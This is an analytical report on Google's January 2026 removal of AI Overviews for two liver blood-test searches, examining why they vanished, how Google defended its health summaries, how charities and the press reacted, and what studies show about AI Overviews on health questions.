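The Guardian is British and TechCrunch is American, so perhaps each saw what Google was showing in its own country. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that overviews appeared less often for searches made from Germany than from the United States. Location within a country seems to matter much less. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) ran 528 searches about baby care and pregnancy from five American cities in September 2024. Between 90.7% and 92.6% of them produced an overview, with no significant difference between cities.

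A difference between Britain and the United States could explain the conflicting results for the variants, since each result may come from only one country. It would not explain the missing overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", because Gizmodo, an American site, and the UK editor of Tom's Guide both found none. Neither says where they searched, but presumably Gizmodo did so in the United States and the editor in Britain.

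Accounts and devices look like weaker explanations. When Grossman and colleagues compared a signed-in browser with an automated service, the cited sources matched about as well as they did between two automated runs. Switching between phone and desktop changed the sources more than switching cities did, but overviews appeared about as often, for 65.6% of searches in their main phone sample and 67.2% in a smaller desktop one. These are averages, so a difference affecting one medical search could easily go unnoticed.

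#### Ordinary variation

Google's systems decide anew for each search whether to show an overview, so one can disappear without anyone having removed it. Xu and colleagues have the best data on how often this happens. Many of their trending searches came up on more than one day, and in 95.92% of 17,867 pairs of these repeated searches, the overview was either present both times or absent both times.

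That agreement overstates how stable the feature is, because most of it comes from searches that never had an overview. Only 13.7% of all searches in the study showed one. If overviews appeared and disappeared about equally often, disappearances made up roughly 2% of the pairs. Dividing 2% by 13.7% gives about 15%, so about one overview in seven had gone when the same search next came up. This estimate is rough because it assumes that repeated searches show overviews as often as the rest.

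Chance could plausibly explain why both "lft" searches lost their overviews. If the two searches varied independently, the probability that both overviews would vanish between the two checks would be about 2%. But the searches are nearly the same, so their overviews would probably tend to vanish together, which puts the probability between 2% and 15%. Medical searches may also be steadier than news searches, because news topics change from day to day in a way that liver tests do not.

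Chance is a much weaker explanation for the missing overviews on the two full questions. The Guardian, The Verge, Gizmodo and Tom's Guide each found no overview for at least one of them, and no outlet reports seeing an overview for either.

Publicity may also have stopped some overviews from appearing. TechBriefly reported that in multiple cases the top result was the Guardian's article about the removal. Google may withhold overviews from searches about breaking news, and it could start treating a liver search as one of these when a news story suddenly becomes the top result. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on only 4.8% of searches that had begun trending within the past five days, against 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer. This is speculative, because trending searches differ from medical ones in many other ways. But it would explain how the reworded searches stopped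 showing overviews within hours of the article without anyone at Google intervening.

#### What evidence would settle it

A proper test would have run a few dozen wordings of the liver searches, some already published and some new, several times a day from London and New York for a few weeks. It would also have included comparison searches, such as ones about kidney or thyroid tests, to show whether overviews were becoming rarer for all laboratory results. If Google had blocked only a list of phrases, the new liver wordings would still show overviews. If it was introducing a block in stages, overviews would disappear from one wording after another and not return. A difference between countries would produce consistently different results in London and New York. With ordinary variation, overviews would come and go in the comparison searches too. If the news coverage was responsible, overviews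 would return once interest faded, but Gizmodo ran its test only two days after the Guardian's article, too early to check for that.

In the page code for seven searches, Xu and colleagues found a hidden message that an AI Overview was "not available for this search". They do not explain what causes it. If the message marks only summaries that Google has suppressed, a saved copy of the liver results page could have shown whether Google blocked the overview or made an ordinary decision not to show one, but no outlet reports having saved a copy.

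Google most likely blocked AI Overviews for the two questions deliberately, then blocked them for the reworded versions after the Guardian published those. This explanation fits every dated test and assumes little. The first claim is much better supported than the second, which rests on a single reported check.

### AI Mode was still on offer

Google still offered to run searches in AI Mode after they lost their overviews, according to TechBriefly, Dataconomy and Storyboard18. Their reports of this, like those of the missing overviews, probably come from TechCrunch's test.

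None of the three includes AI Mode's answer about liver test ranges. AI Mode might have prompted for the patient's age and sex, or it might have produced the same bare list of numbers. Nobody seems to have published the answer, although a reporter who had just found the overviews missing could have seen it with one more click. After the removal, a person had to ask for an AI-written answer to see one, but that does not establish that Google considered its AI unfit to answer the question.

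In November, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* that Google was testing search pages without the AI Mode tab and without the "Ask anything" box for follow-up questions inside overviews. The tab matters more for the liver questions, because a search with no overview has no such box anyway. The test does not indicate that Google plans to withdraw AI Mode from health questions.

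### Has anyone tested the searches since?

There is no known published retest of the four liver wordings after January, so it is unclear whether those searches show overviews in December 2026. Anyone could get a provisional answer by running them.

Google kept using AI Overviews heavily for health searches. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from 16 to 18 September 2026, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The questions came from a benchmark of realistic health conversations, and their median length was 31 words. Longer searches trigger more overviews, so we can't assume the same rate for a three-word search such as "lft reference range". But only about one in 28 of these detailed questions had no overview, so if the liver questions still come up without one, a lasting block would be a better explanation than chance.

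The test is now harder to repeat. In October, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, reported that some overviews on desktop computers had lost the label that identifies them, while the phone version kept it. A person might mistake an unlabelled summary for something else. An automated test could miss it if, like the program Xu and colleagues used in the spring, it finds overviews by searching the page for the words "AI Overview".

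## What did Google say in public, and how well does its defence hold?

Google defended its health summaries throughout January 2026, but it did not explain in any of its published replies to the press why two of them had disappeared.

### What Google told each outlet

Google first responded to the Guardian, for its article of 2 January. According to Search Engine Journal, a spokesperson said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that from what Google could assess, the summaries linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. Google also told the Guardian that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were "factual and helpful", and that they were "on a par" in accuracy with other search features, such as featured snippets. It said it would take action under its policies when an overview misinterpreted a web page or missed context.

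By 11 January the Guardian was asking Google about summaries that no longer appeared. In the version of its reply that Tom's Guide printed, Google said, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search." It added that where overviews miss some context, it works to make "broad improvements" and also acts under its policies "where appropriate".

Google spokesperson Davis Thompson gave The Verge a longer statement the same day, according to the copy at The Verge Today. Thompson repeated the "vast majority" claim, with "accurate information" in place of "factual and helpful", and said Google's own clinicians had reviewed the examples shared with the company. They found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. Gizmodo received nearly the same text by email for its 13 January article.

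Google gave Tom's Guide, which contacted it separately, a shorter statement but more background. It said that its clinicians had used the National Academy of Medicine's framework for credible sources, and that many of the Guardian's examples were too incomplete to show the full context. It also defended the overview about diet for people with pancreatic cancer.

Google later responded to another Guardian report, which the Irish Examiner ran as *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. A spokesperson said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that overviews don't encourage people to seek medical advice. The spokesperson said overviews carry a disclaimer and also "frequently" mention seeking medical attention in their own text, when appropriate.

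### What Google left out

Google never told these outlets that it had removed the two liver summaries, why it had done so, or how many other searches had lost theirs. Its refusal to comment on "individual removals" comes close to an admission, but a company with that policy could give the same answer about a summary that had disappeared by chance. Google also described what it does when an overview misses context, but didn't say whether the liver summaries had missed any.

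Google does explain some removals. In March 2026 it withdrew "What People Suggest", an experimental feature that used AI to organise health comments from online discussions. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) reports that Google told the Guardian it was simplifying the results page, not responding to concerns about quality or safety. This explanation covered a whole feature, so Google can fairly say that it still doesn't comment on individual results.

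But Google does keep a public record of some individual removals. When it takes down search results for legal reasons, it commits in its content policies to showing a notice where possible and reporting the removal to Lumen, a database that tracks online restrictions on speech. A similar notice on the liver searches would have settled most of what reporters tried to work out by typing in different wordings.

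### "Not inaccurate" in "many instances"

Google did not say how many examples its clinicians reviewed, how many they cleared, or what they concluded about the others. "Many" could mean six out of ten or six out of thirty. The clinicians may have found the remaining summaries wrong or been unable to judge them. The overview that listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer was false, so it was presumably one of the instances Google did not discuss.

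"Not inaccurate" is a weak defence of the liver summaries, because the British Liver Trust had complained mainly about missing context. Google's clinicians could agree with the whole complaint and still call the numbers "not inaccurate".

Google's point about expert advice is reasonable for many health searches, but it is a weaker defence here. A patient who has just concluded from the numbers that there is nothing to discuss is unlikely to act on a closing line about consulting a professional.

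The "vast majority" claim is hard to test because Google gave no figure and did not define accuracy. It may not be a claim about health, because "vast majority" in Thompson's statement grammatically refers to AI Overviews as a whole, although the words "particularly for topics like health" come just before it. Even if 99% of health overviews were accurate, a million in every 100 million would be inaccurate.

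### Are featured snippets a good standard?

The comparison with featured snippets dates from May 2024, and none of the coverage of Google's January reply mentions a newer test.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* examined 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy, and found that the overview and the snippet were inconsistent with each other in 33% of the cases where both appeared. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so the two features' error rates in these cases must add up to at least 33%. If the rates are equal, as Google says, each feature must be wrong at least 16.5% of the time.

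The true minimum could be lower, since the researchers may have counted some pairs as inconsistent when neither answer was false. The searches also covered only one area of health, so the figure may not apply to liver tests. But being "on a par with featured snippets" is reassuring only if the snippets are accurate, and Google has not published evidence that they are.

### The National Academy of Medicine's framework

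The National Academy of Medicine is an American non-profit that advises on health. The framework Google mentioned is almost certainly the one in *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (2021), by experts the academy convened. The paper gives the experts' own views, not official recommendations from the academy.

YouTube, which Google owns, sponsored the project. Its representatives attended the first hour of the group's opening session to explain the company's policies and goals, and did not attend later sessions. Neither YouTube nor the academy paid the experts. The sponsorship isn't much of a reason to distrust the paper, which describes the framework's limits more openly than Google did.

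The framework has three principles:

- **Science-based.** A source should offer information that agrees with the best scientific evidence available at the time, and should meet standards for creating, reviewing and presenting it.
- **Objective.** It should reduce the influence of financial and other conflicts of interest.
- **Transparent and accountable.** It should disclose the limits of its information, its conflicts and its mistakes.

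Under each principle the experts list attributes of a credible source, such as the use of citations. They expect a source to have most of these attributes but reject a numerical score, because some matter more than others. They suggest that platforms that cannot vet every organisation start by presuming that accredited universities and hospitals, established medical journals and government bodies are credible, and look more closely at other non-profits, including many charities. The 2021 paper covers only non-profit and government organisations in the United States, though the experts think some of it applies elsewhere.

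A reviewer would presumably approve Johns Hopkins University, which Google cited in the pancreatic dispute, as a source. But the reviewer would still need to check whether the overview accurately reflected the university's page.

Suppose a teaching hospital publishes its laboratory's range for ALT, and adds that other laboratories use different ranges and that a normal result does not rule out liver disease. An overview copies the range, leaves out both caveats and links to the hospital. A reviewer who applied the framework perfectly would still approve the source, because the hospital is credible. To find the omission, the reviewer would have to compare the overview with the page. They would then have to consider whether the numbers suited the person searching. These checks are needed even when the sources are good, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited pages and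 the faithfulness of the summaries were largely independent.

The experts themselves warn against relying on sources alone. They call a source's credibility "at most, an indicator of information quality and by no means a guarantee", and note that even the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge airborne transmission of COVID-19. They want platforms to assess content as well, and mention the risk that platforms will repackage information without important context, which is very close to the British Liver Trust's complaint. The follow-up paper, *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media Phase 2*, repeats that identifying credible sources may not be enough.

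The framework has no method for deciding whether a statement about blood tests is accurate, so Google's clinicians must also have used their own medical judgement. That judgement may have been very good, but Google has not published the clinicians' specialties, their criteria or their verdict on any single liver summary. The 2021 paper suggests that platforms give quality checks to an independent third party, because a platform has a financial and political stake in the outcome. Google used an internal team, so outsiders have good reason to want more than the team's overall conclusion.

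### Incomplete screenshots

Google's objection is fair where the image might have cut off a caveat just below the visible text. But the missing text also weakens Google's own defence. If an image showed too little for the Guardian's experts to judge, it also showed too little for Google's clinicians, unless they had recovered the full text. Google has not said whether they did.

A partial screenshot may also show exactly what a user saw. Google says on its help page that phone users can select "Show more" at the bottom of an overview to open a detailed view. Some people will read only the first few lines and miss any caveat behind that button. None of the second-hand accounts makes clear whether the Guardian's screenshots ended at that button or the newspaper cropped them further.

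In 2024 Google encouraged anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to check it by running the search. That works badly for AI Overviews, because their answers change from one search to the next. The Guardian had noticed these changes, and *Google Search* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for children, found them again in tests from May to July. After Google removed the liver summaries, running the search no longer showed them.

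Google is much better placed than anyone else to produce the missing text. When a user reports a bad overview with the feedback button, Google receives the search and its results along with the complaint. It has not said whether it also stores overviews that nobody reports. If it had copies of the disputed overviews, it could have published them next to the Guardian's screenshots. If the full liver summaries contained the caveats, publishing them would have been a far better reply than the one Google gave.

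### Which policies let Google take down an AI Overview?

Google does not seem to have published a policy specifically for AI Overviews. Common Sense Media reported in July 2026 that Google's collection of content policies for Search mentions neither AI Overviews nor AI Mode. In a separate document, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025), Google says that overviews must follow the general content policies for Search and "some" of the policies for features such as featured snippets and autocomplete, but it does not list which ones.

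The general policies deal with child sexual abuse material, some kinds of personal information, spam, requests from site owners and legal removals. None of these has anything to do with a blood test range. Google has stricter rules for search features, because people may think that content presented in this way is better or more credible than an ordinary web result. Two of these rules are relevant:

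- The rule on medical content bans anything that contradicts "scientific or medical consensus and evidence-based best practices".
- The rule on dangerous content bans material that could directly facilitate "serious and immediate harm". Its examples include eating disorders.

Google may remove offending content by hand after trained experts have reviewed the case. It applies both rules to featured snippets too, and also bans snippets that contradict expert consensus on medical topics. It uses reports from the public to find snippets to remove.

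If these rules cover AI Overviews, Google had clear grounds to act on the vaginal cancer summary, which was medically false, and a reasonable case for removing the pancreatic cancer summary. The rule on dangerous content might also cover some of the summaries about eating disorders, depending on their exact wording, which the press did not print.

The liver summaries are a much worse fit. A correct reference range does not contradict medical consensus, and the British Liver Trust feared that patients would miss follow-up appointments, a harm that may be serious but is not immediate. To cover these summaries, Google would have to read "evidence-based best practices" as including an explanation of how a patient should interpret the number. Yet the liver summaries disappeared, while Tom's Guide still found an overview for vaginal cancer symptoms, without the earlier error.

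Google can also withhold an overview that breaks no rule. An overview appears only if it meets Google's conditions on added value and confidence, so Google could have accepted the liver numbers as accurate and still decided that an overview was a poor way to present them.

This seems the likelier basis for the removal because it fits everything Google said in January. To remove the summaries under its content policies, Google would have had to judge them dangerous or contrary to medical consensus while its spokespeople were defending many of the examples as "not inaccurate".

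### The case for broad fixes

Google has a good argument for preferring broad improvements to individual removals. If there are 20 common blood tests and 10 ordinary ways to ask for the normal range of each, there are 200 possible searches, even without counting those that mention age, sex or pregnancy. Blocking two phrases helps only the people who type them. If every overview about a reference range directed readers to the range on their own test report, Google would help people whose searches no journalist had tested.

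Removing overviews also takes away useful answers. The ordinary excerpts that replaced the liver summaries can leave out a patient's age and sex just as easily, and a good overview might do better. Menczer worries about hidden harm but credits AI health tools with plain-language explanations, round-the-clock availability and better access for people who face language or literacy barriers. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results.

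Whether Google should withhold overviews on a subject depends on how often they mislead and how much harm the misleading ones do. Suppose that, compared with showing ordinary results, one misleading overview does enough harm to cancel the benefit of 50 good ones. Google should then withhold overviews if more than one in 51, or about 2%, is misleading. The figure of 50 is invented, and it would be far too high for a question about blisters. But for serious diseases, withholding overviews could be right even if the "vast majority" were accurate. Google could therefore be right to keep overviews for most health searches while switching them off for liver test ranges until it had improved them.

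Google's narrow visible response weakens its argument. It seems to have removed overviews for only a few wordings, which looks very like the one-by-one fixing it disowned in 2024. Google did not describe a broader fix for blood test ranges to any of these outlets or say when one would arrive, though the removals may have been a sensible stopgap while engineers worked on one. The best public sign of an improvement is the corrected answer about pap tests, which comes from one reporter's search.

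## How did charities, the press and the search industry judge the partial removal?

Health charities welcomed the removal but thought it far too narrow. Technology reporters mostly agreed, though several overstated the change. Writers on the search industry were more interested in what makes Google switch a summary off. The charities' view deserves the most attention, partly because they had complained to Google about one of the two liver searches roughly six months before it acted.

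### Why the charities wanted more

Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust told the Guardian that the removal was "excellent news", but her "bigger concern" was that it was "nit-picking a single search result". Google could shut off that one overview and leave the wider problem of AI Overviews for health untouched. *AI-generated health summaries removed*, a news page from the British diabetes charity DRWF, has the fullest version of her comments. Sue Farrington, chair of the Patient Information Forum (PIF), a British membership body for people who produce health information, called the removal "a good result" but "only the very first step". The trust and PIF had been campaigning together, so their agreement is not very surprising.

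The trust sounded happier by 29 January, when the British Liver Trust (2026) wrote that Google had "adjusted" its liver summaries and took this as proof that "expert-led feedback" can bring about change. Its chief executive, Pamela Healy, was pleased to see "improvements" in the summaries, whereas Hebditch, in an almost identical quotation, had been pleased to see their removal. The trust was probably describing the same removal in kinder words. Google may have brought back a better liver summary by then, but the trust doesn't describe one and no outlet reports seeing one. Healy still warned that rewording a question might produce a misleading overview.

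TechSpot, a technology site, pointed out that Google had also left disputed overviews about cancer and mental health in place. Google defended keeping them with the same argument it had used for the Guardian's examples in general, which doesn't explain why it removed only the liver summaries.

Some of the other summaries may have been more dangerous. In May 2025 the Patient Information Forum and two large charities, Marie Curie and Macmillan Cancer Support, compiled complaints in *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. The mental health charity Mind contributed examples that the January coverage lacked. It reported that overviews for "I'm being spied on", a search that someone with psychosis might make, could focus on identifying the spy and taking the threat seriously. Another overview recommended eating only one 500-calorie meal on some days, which Mind considered harmful for people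 with eating disorders. These may not be the summaries that Mind discussed with the Guardian, and Google may have changed them before January. If they were still appearing, it is hard to see why Google would remove a list of liver values first.

### What Google had already received in 2025

The May 2025 report also includes a complaint from the British Liver Trust about the search "What is the normal range for liver blood tests". This is the exact wording of one of the two searches from which Google removed overviews in January. The trust wrote that the first summary was accurate only for adult men, and that three of its references were American and one was Indian. It also warned about false reassurance, as it did again in January.

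The trust added that the results could differ from what is considered normal "by up to a factor of 10". That seems too large for an enzyme such as ALT, but different units might explain it. British laboratories usually report albumin in grams per litre and American ones in grams per decilitre, so the same healthy result is 40 in Britain and 4 in the United States. A British patient who compared the two would probably be confused or alarmed rather than falsely reassured.

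The same report includes Pancreatic Cancer UK's objection to the advice on fatty food. According to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, Google received the report in July 2025, and PIF then worked with the Guardian on its articles in early 2026. Google had therefore already received complaints about at least two of the newspaper's best-known examples. Because the same charities judged the summaries both times, the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm their findings.

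Google may have read the report mainly as a demand for a policy change. The report's first recommendation was that Google suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had resolved the accuracy and safety problems. Google could reasonably refuse that and still fix individual summaries. PIF does not describe Google's reply, but the charities made much the same objections to the liver and pancreatic summaries in January as in May, so any work Google did in between had not solved either problem.

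### The charities' own interests

Charities lose visitors when Google answers a question itself. The Patient Information Forum (PIF) surveyed 62 organisations between August and October 2025 (*Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews*). More than six in ten had seen visits to their websites fall since overviews launched, and one in ten said the fall was affecting their income.

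McPhee (2026) reported in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that views of Blood Cancer UK's leukaemia page had fallen by 53%, while views of its general information hub had stayed comparatively stable. Kate Keightley of the charity thought the losses were concentrated in "narrow, factual searches" that an overview can answer directly. A search for the normal range of a liver test is also narrow and factual, so the British Liver Trust presumably stood to gain visitors from the removal.

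The clinical evidence still supports the trust's main warning about liver disease. The charities' interests matter more when they propose remedies. PIF wants Google to prioritise verified British sources, and suggests basing verification on the PIF TICK, a quality mark that PIF itself runs. The idea may well be sensible, but Google would be right to seek independent advice on it.

The survey's headline finding was that nearly half of the organisations had seen inaccuracies in overviews about their subject. This doesn't show how often overviews are wrong, because a charity that had seen one bad summary among hundreds would count the same as a charity that had seen only bad ones. Nearly one in ten, or about six organisations, said they had evidence of users affected by misinformation from overviews, which is a less quoted but more worrying result. PIF gives no details of these cases, so they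 might range from a confused phone call to a missed diagnosis.

The charities did not treat the January removal as a solution. In November, 115 organisations asked the British government to bring together AI companies, regulators and patient groups to agree minimum safety standards, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*. The Forum's list of demands no longer included a suspension of health summaries. Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, was among the signatories, and Hebditch said there were still "no consistent safeguards" to ensure that AI answers came from reliable sources.

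### Where the technology press overstated the change

Android Authority made the charities' argument in more technical terms, calling the system's protections "limited, not total". This was right about health searches as a whole, but its evidence from reworded liver searches was probably out of date. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns* informed readers better because it reported both the Guardian's finding that reworded searches still produced summaries and the later test that found none.

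Other outlets made the removal sound wider than it was. In The Verge, O'Brien wrote that Google had given false information for certain medical searches and that "those results appear to have been removed", then quoted the Guardian on dietary advice for pancreatic cancer. A reader would naturally conclude that this advice had been removed too, but the reported removals concerned only liver tests. EMARKETER wrote that Google had disabled overviews for "queries about liver tests", which could cover hundreds of searches, but the Guardian had named only two.

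eWeek exaggerated the danger, with a reference to misinformation that "could literally kill patients". Pancreatic Cancer UK did fear that its patients might become too weak for treatment, so the phrase has some basis. But eWeek also called the liver summaries "potentially deadly guidance", and nobody had identified a patient who came to harm after reading one.

Gizmodo focused more on the timing, as OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving into health that month. OpenAI had said that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users sent a health-related prompt each week, and it had bought Torch, a startup that tracks medical records. Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information* also linked the removal to the launch of ChatGPT Health. EMARKETER suggested that Google removed the overviews because it did not want people to think its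 models gave faulty health guidance while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing health tools for consumers.

The dates only modestly support this theory. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health between the Guardian's two articles, so the launch could have added to the pressure on Google. Anthropic announced its tools only after the Guardian had reported the removal. The newspaper's investigation is enough to explain Google's decision.

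The comparison also has a limit that Gizmodo did not discuss. A chatbot with access to a patient's records could, in principle, use the patient's age, sex and the range printed by the laboratory, whereas a liver overview could not use these details when the search didn't include them. The new products could therefore avoid this mistake, though they might make others.

### How the search industry read it

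In Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*, Matt G. Southern's practical lesson for people who run websites was that the removal suggests Google will disable certain summaries "when the scrutiny gets intense". He left open how quickly Google can reduce people's exposure once a type of medical search draws criticism.

The two overviews were gone within nine days of the Guardian's first article, and those for the reworded searches may have disappeared within about a day of the newspaper's last check. But the removal came about six months after Google received the charities' report in July 2025. Google's engineers can evidently switch off an overview quickly, so the delay probably came from deciding whether to do it.

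EMARKETER took a milder view of the errors, concluding that some overviews omit important context "rather than be wholly unreliable", and advised AI companies not to oversell their products. It also cited a July 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 63% of respondents considered health overviews at least somewhat reliable, including 8% who considered them very reliable. Readers with doubts may check the answer elsewhere, but even someone who finds the overviews only somewhat reliable may not do so after reading that their test result is normal. General scepticism is also little help against an omission, because the reader has to know what is missing.

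SE Ranking, a company that sells search-tracking software, thought the Guardian had focused on the smaller problem. Deda (2026) used German searches to argue that overviews rely too heavily on YouTube, commercial sites and general blogs. Her article, *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, came out three days after news of the removal but did not discuss the removal. If she is right, switching off two summaries achieves very little, because Google builds thousands of others from the same kinds of pages.

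The liver case does not fit her argument very well. Even a good American hospital page can give a British patient the wrong range, and a summary can drop the caveats from any page. Better sources would have helped only if Google had also matched them to the reader's country and kept the caveats.

SE Ranking also has a commercial interest in the argument. The same article recommends its AI Overviews Tracker, which shows publishers which searches trigger overviews and which sites the overviews cite. SE Ranking can sell more trackers if publishers worry about those citations. This is a reason to examine closely how the company decided which sources were "less reliable", though it casts less doubt on a simple count of links to YouTube.

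### The BMJ blog and the OECD listing

In November 2025, before the Guardian's investigation, two academics, van Kolfschooten and Gross, called for regulators to treat AI-written search results as health communication, with standards for accuracy and accountability. In *Invisible prescribers*, published on a blog of the BMJ, the British medical journal, they argued that an AI Overview can act like an unsupervised prescriber. Their reasons were that a model can invent a plausible falsehood, that a confident answer can persuade someone to stop or delay treatment, and that people who never chose to consult an AI system cannot permanently turn the summaries off.

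They best anticipated the liver dispute in their third point, because people who typed an ordinary question received an AI answer by default. Their evidence on hallucination is weaker. They wrote that AI models hallucinate in "as many as 48%" of responses, but that is a maximum for AI models, not a rate for AI Overviews. They also wrote that Google's extra scrutiny of health searches did not appear to extend to AI Overviews, although Google had said in its March 2025 explainer that it did. On their view, the January removal would fall short even if permanent, because Google alone decided what to remove and owed nobody an explanation.

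The OECD monitor's entry on the case covers the original investigation and does not assess the removal. It classifies the case as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the harm was "realized and ongoing", and lists injury and death among the types of harm. But the AI-generated explanation for this classification cites only experts' warnings that the summaries could cause harm, so "hazard" would have been the better label by the entry's own distinction. The site warns readers not to report its contents as the OECD's official view.

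### Did Google's correction process work?

There is a fair case that Google's correction process worked. Its clinicians reviewed the examples, and the two liver summaries disappeared. The Guardian found that reworded searches still produced overviews. The Independent reported that Google told the press it was reviewing them, and a test several hours after the Guardian's article found none. When Tom's Guide checked the overview on vaginal cancer, it was correct about pap tests. Google may also fix many summaries after ordinary user feedback. Those fixes would not make the news, so press coverage could easily make Google look more dependent on journalists than it is.

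The history of the liver search is strong evidence on the other side. A charity that specialises in liver disease gave Google the exact wording and the medical objection in July 2025, but the overview was still misleading people when the Guardian tested it. There was also a precedent from the 2024 launch, when The Decoder, a technology site, reported that Google had removed a viral overview advising people with kidney stones to drink urine, but that similar searches still produced the same tip.

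Charities can sometimes correct an overview themselves. The MS Society found one that described secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as following the primary progressive form, when the two are separate diagnoses with different treatments. It published a web page addressing that specific point, and the overview then gave the right answer. But the charity had noticed the mistake only by chance, and the May 2025 report warned that finding and correcting AI errors was "not a sustainable approach" for charities short of resources.

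The rest of that report could help to compare the two explanations because it includes errors that the January coverage did not mention. For example, one overview seemed to promote ginger as a migraine treatment, and another suggested that injuries might promote sarcoma, a type of cancer. If Google had corrected most of these errors by January without any publicity, the liver search would look like an unlucky exception. No outlet reports having checked, and doing so would require running each search many times because the answers vary.

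So far, the evidence better supports the view that this fix depended on the press. The British Liver Trust had found the error months earlier, and the Guardian's main contribution was to make it public.

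## How reliable are AI Overviews on health questions more widely?

The Guardian and the charities found bad summaries but did not count the good ones. Several research teams and search companies have run thousands of health searches to measure how often an AI Overview appears, which pages it cites and how reliable its answer is. Most of the faults they found are omissions, as with the liver summaries. Some of the most alarming figures mean less than they seem to.

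### How often do health searches show an overview?

The largest sample, from Ahrefs, covered 13.4 million medical searches on desktop computers in September 2025, according to Law in *What Triggers AI Overviews?*, and 44.1% of them triggered an overview. In December 2025 SE Ranking ran 50,807 German health searches from Berlin, and Search Engine Journal reports that more than 82% of them produced an overview. In the September 2026 test by Agnoli and colleagues, the rate was 96.4%.

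Those three figures look like a steep rise, but two other samples spoil the pattern.

| Source | What the researchers searched for | When | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* | 1,508 full questions about baby care and pregnancy | April 2025 | 84% |
| Law | 13.4 million medical keywords | September 2025 | 44.1% |
| Deda, for SE Ranking | 50,807 German health searches | December 2025 | Over 82% |
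| Xu and colleagues | 278 trending American health searches | March–April 2026 | 26.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 detailed health questions | September 2026 | 96.4% |

These differences are much more likely to come from the kinds of search the researchers typed in than from a trend. A trend would mean that Google halved its health overviews during 2025, nearly doubled them within three months, cut them by two-thirds in the spring and then more than tripled them.

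In Law's data for a single month, overviews appeared for 9.5% of one-word searches and 46.4% of those with seven words or more. They appeared for 57.9% of questions and 15.5% of other searches. The baby-care sample consisted entirely of questions, and the September 2026 questions were long, so both were bound to produce high rates. Rates also vary by country, and trending searches are unusual too.

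Even the Ahrefs figure counts each keyword once, however often people search for it, so it doesn't measure the share of medical searches that show an overview. None of these five studies ran the same health searches at regular intervals, which is necessary to measure a trend.

The September 2026 figure helps to show how narrow the January removal was. Eight months later, almost every health question in the test still brought up an overview. Agnoli and colleagues classed 720 questions as high risk because they described possible emergencies or because an oversimplified answer could leave out something crucial. At least 693 of these (96%) also got an overview.

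Google's rule for showing overviews implies that its systems must have had high confidence in nearly all of these answers. Google seems able to limit overviews on a whole subject, since only 7.7% of the self-harm searches in Law's data triggered one. There is no sign that it did the same for health in general after January.

### Where the German summaries got their information

Deda counted the pages that the German overviews cited. YouTube was cited most often, with 20,621 of 465,823 citations, or 4.43%. NDR, a public broadcaster, had 3.04%, and the MSD Manuals, a long-established medical reference work, had 2.08%. Only 34.45% of citations went to the kinds of publisher that SE Ranking considered "more reliable". Government bodies and academic journals together supplied just over 1%.

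The YouTube figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it compares single websites with a platform that carries videos from thousands of publishers, including both hospitals and people with no medical training. SE Ranking found that 24 of the 25 videos that overviews cited most came from medical channels, such as those of hospitals and clinics. However, those 25 videos account for less than 1% of the YouTube links, and the rest could be much worse.

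Deda also points out that YouTube ranked only 11th among ordinary search results, which suggests that overviews cite it more heavily. But her count of ordinary results leaves out the separate video features that Google often adds to the page. Xu and colleagues, who collected all the first-page links in their American searches, found that for health, YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms made up a smaller share of the links in overviews (10.7%) than of the links on the page (26.7%).

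SE Ranking's division of sources into reliable and unreliable is fairly crude. The "more reliable" group includes online pharmacies and health insurers. Everything outside the listed types counts as "less reliable", including NDR, although Deda herself calls its general health information reliable. A hospital's YouTube video presumably belongs to the same group. The company classified publishers and did not check the content of any overview, so the remaining 65.55% is not an error rate. The searches were also run in one language, from one city, in one month.

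On average, only 36% of the individual pages that an overview cited were among the top ten ordinary results for the same search, and 26% were not in the top 100. Someone who scrolls down to check an overview will therefore see mostly different pages. This could be a more independent check, but it also means the reader would not have found many of the overview's sources on their own.

### Baby care and pregnancy

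For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, researchers took questions from a log of Bing searches and reworded some to ask whether something was "safe" or "unsafe". People, not a model, judged most aspects of the answers. The 33% inconsistency rate comes from the 322 results pages that showed both an overview and a featured snippet.

Only 1.8% of the pairs, about six pages, gave opposite answers, such as yes and no. In 18.7% the numbers didn't match, and in 11.8% the answers differed in some other way, such as how serious a risk was or which babies the advice applied to. For questions that began with "when", 57.4% of pairs disagreed on a figure. This is a concern for searches about reference ranges, where the answer is a set of numbers. People who read only the parts that Google highlighted would have seen more conflict, because those parts disagreed in 40.7% of pairs.

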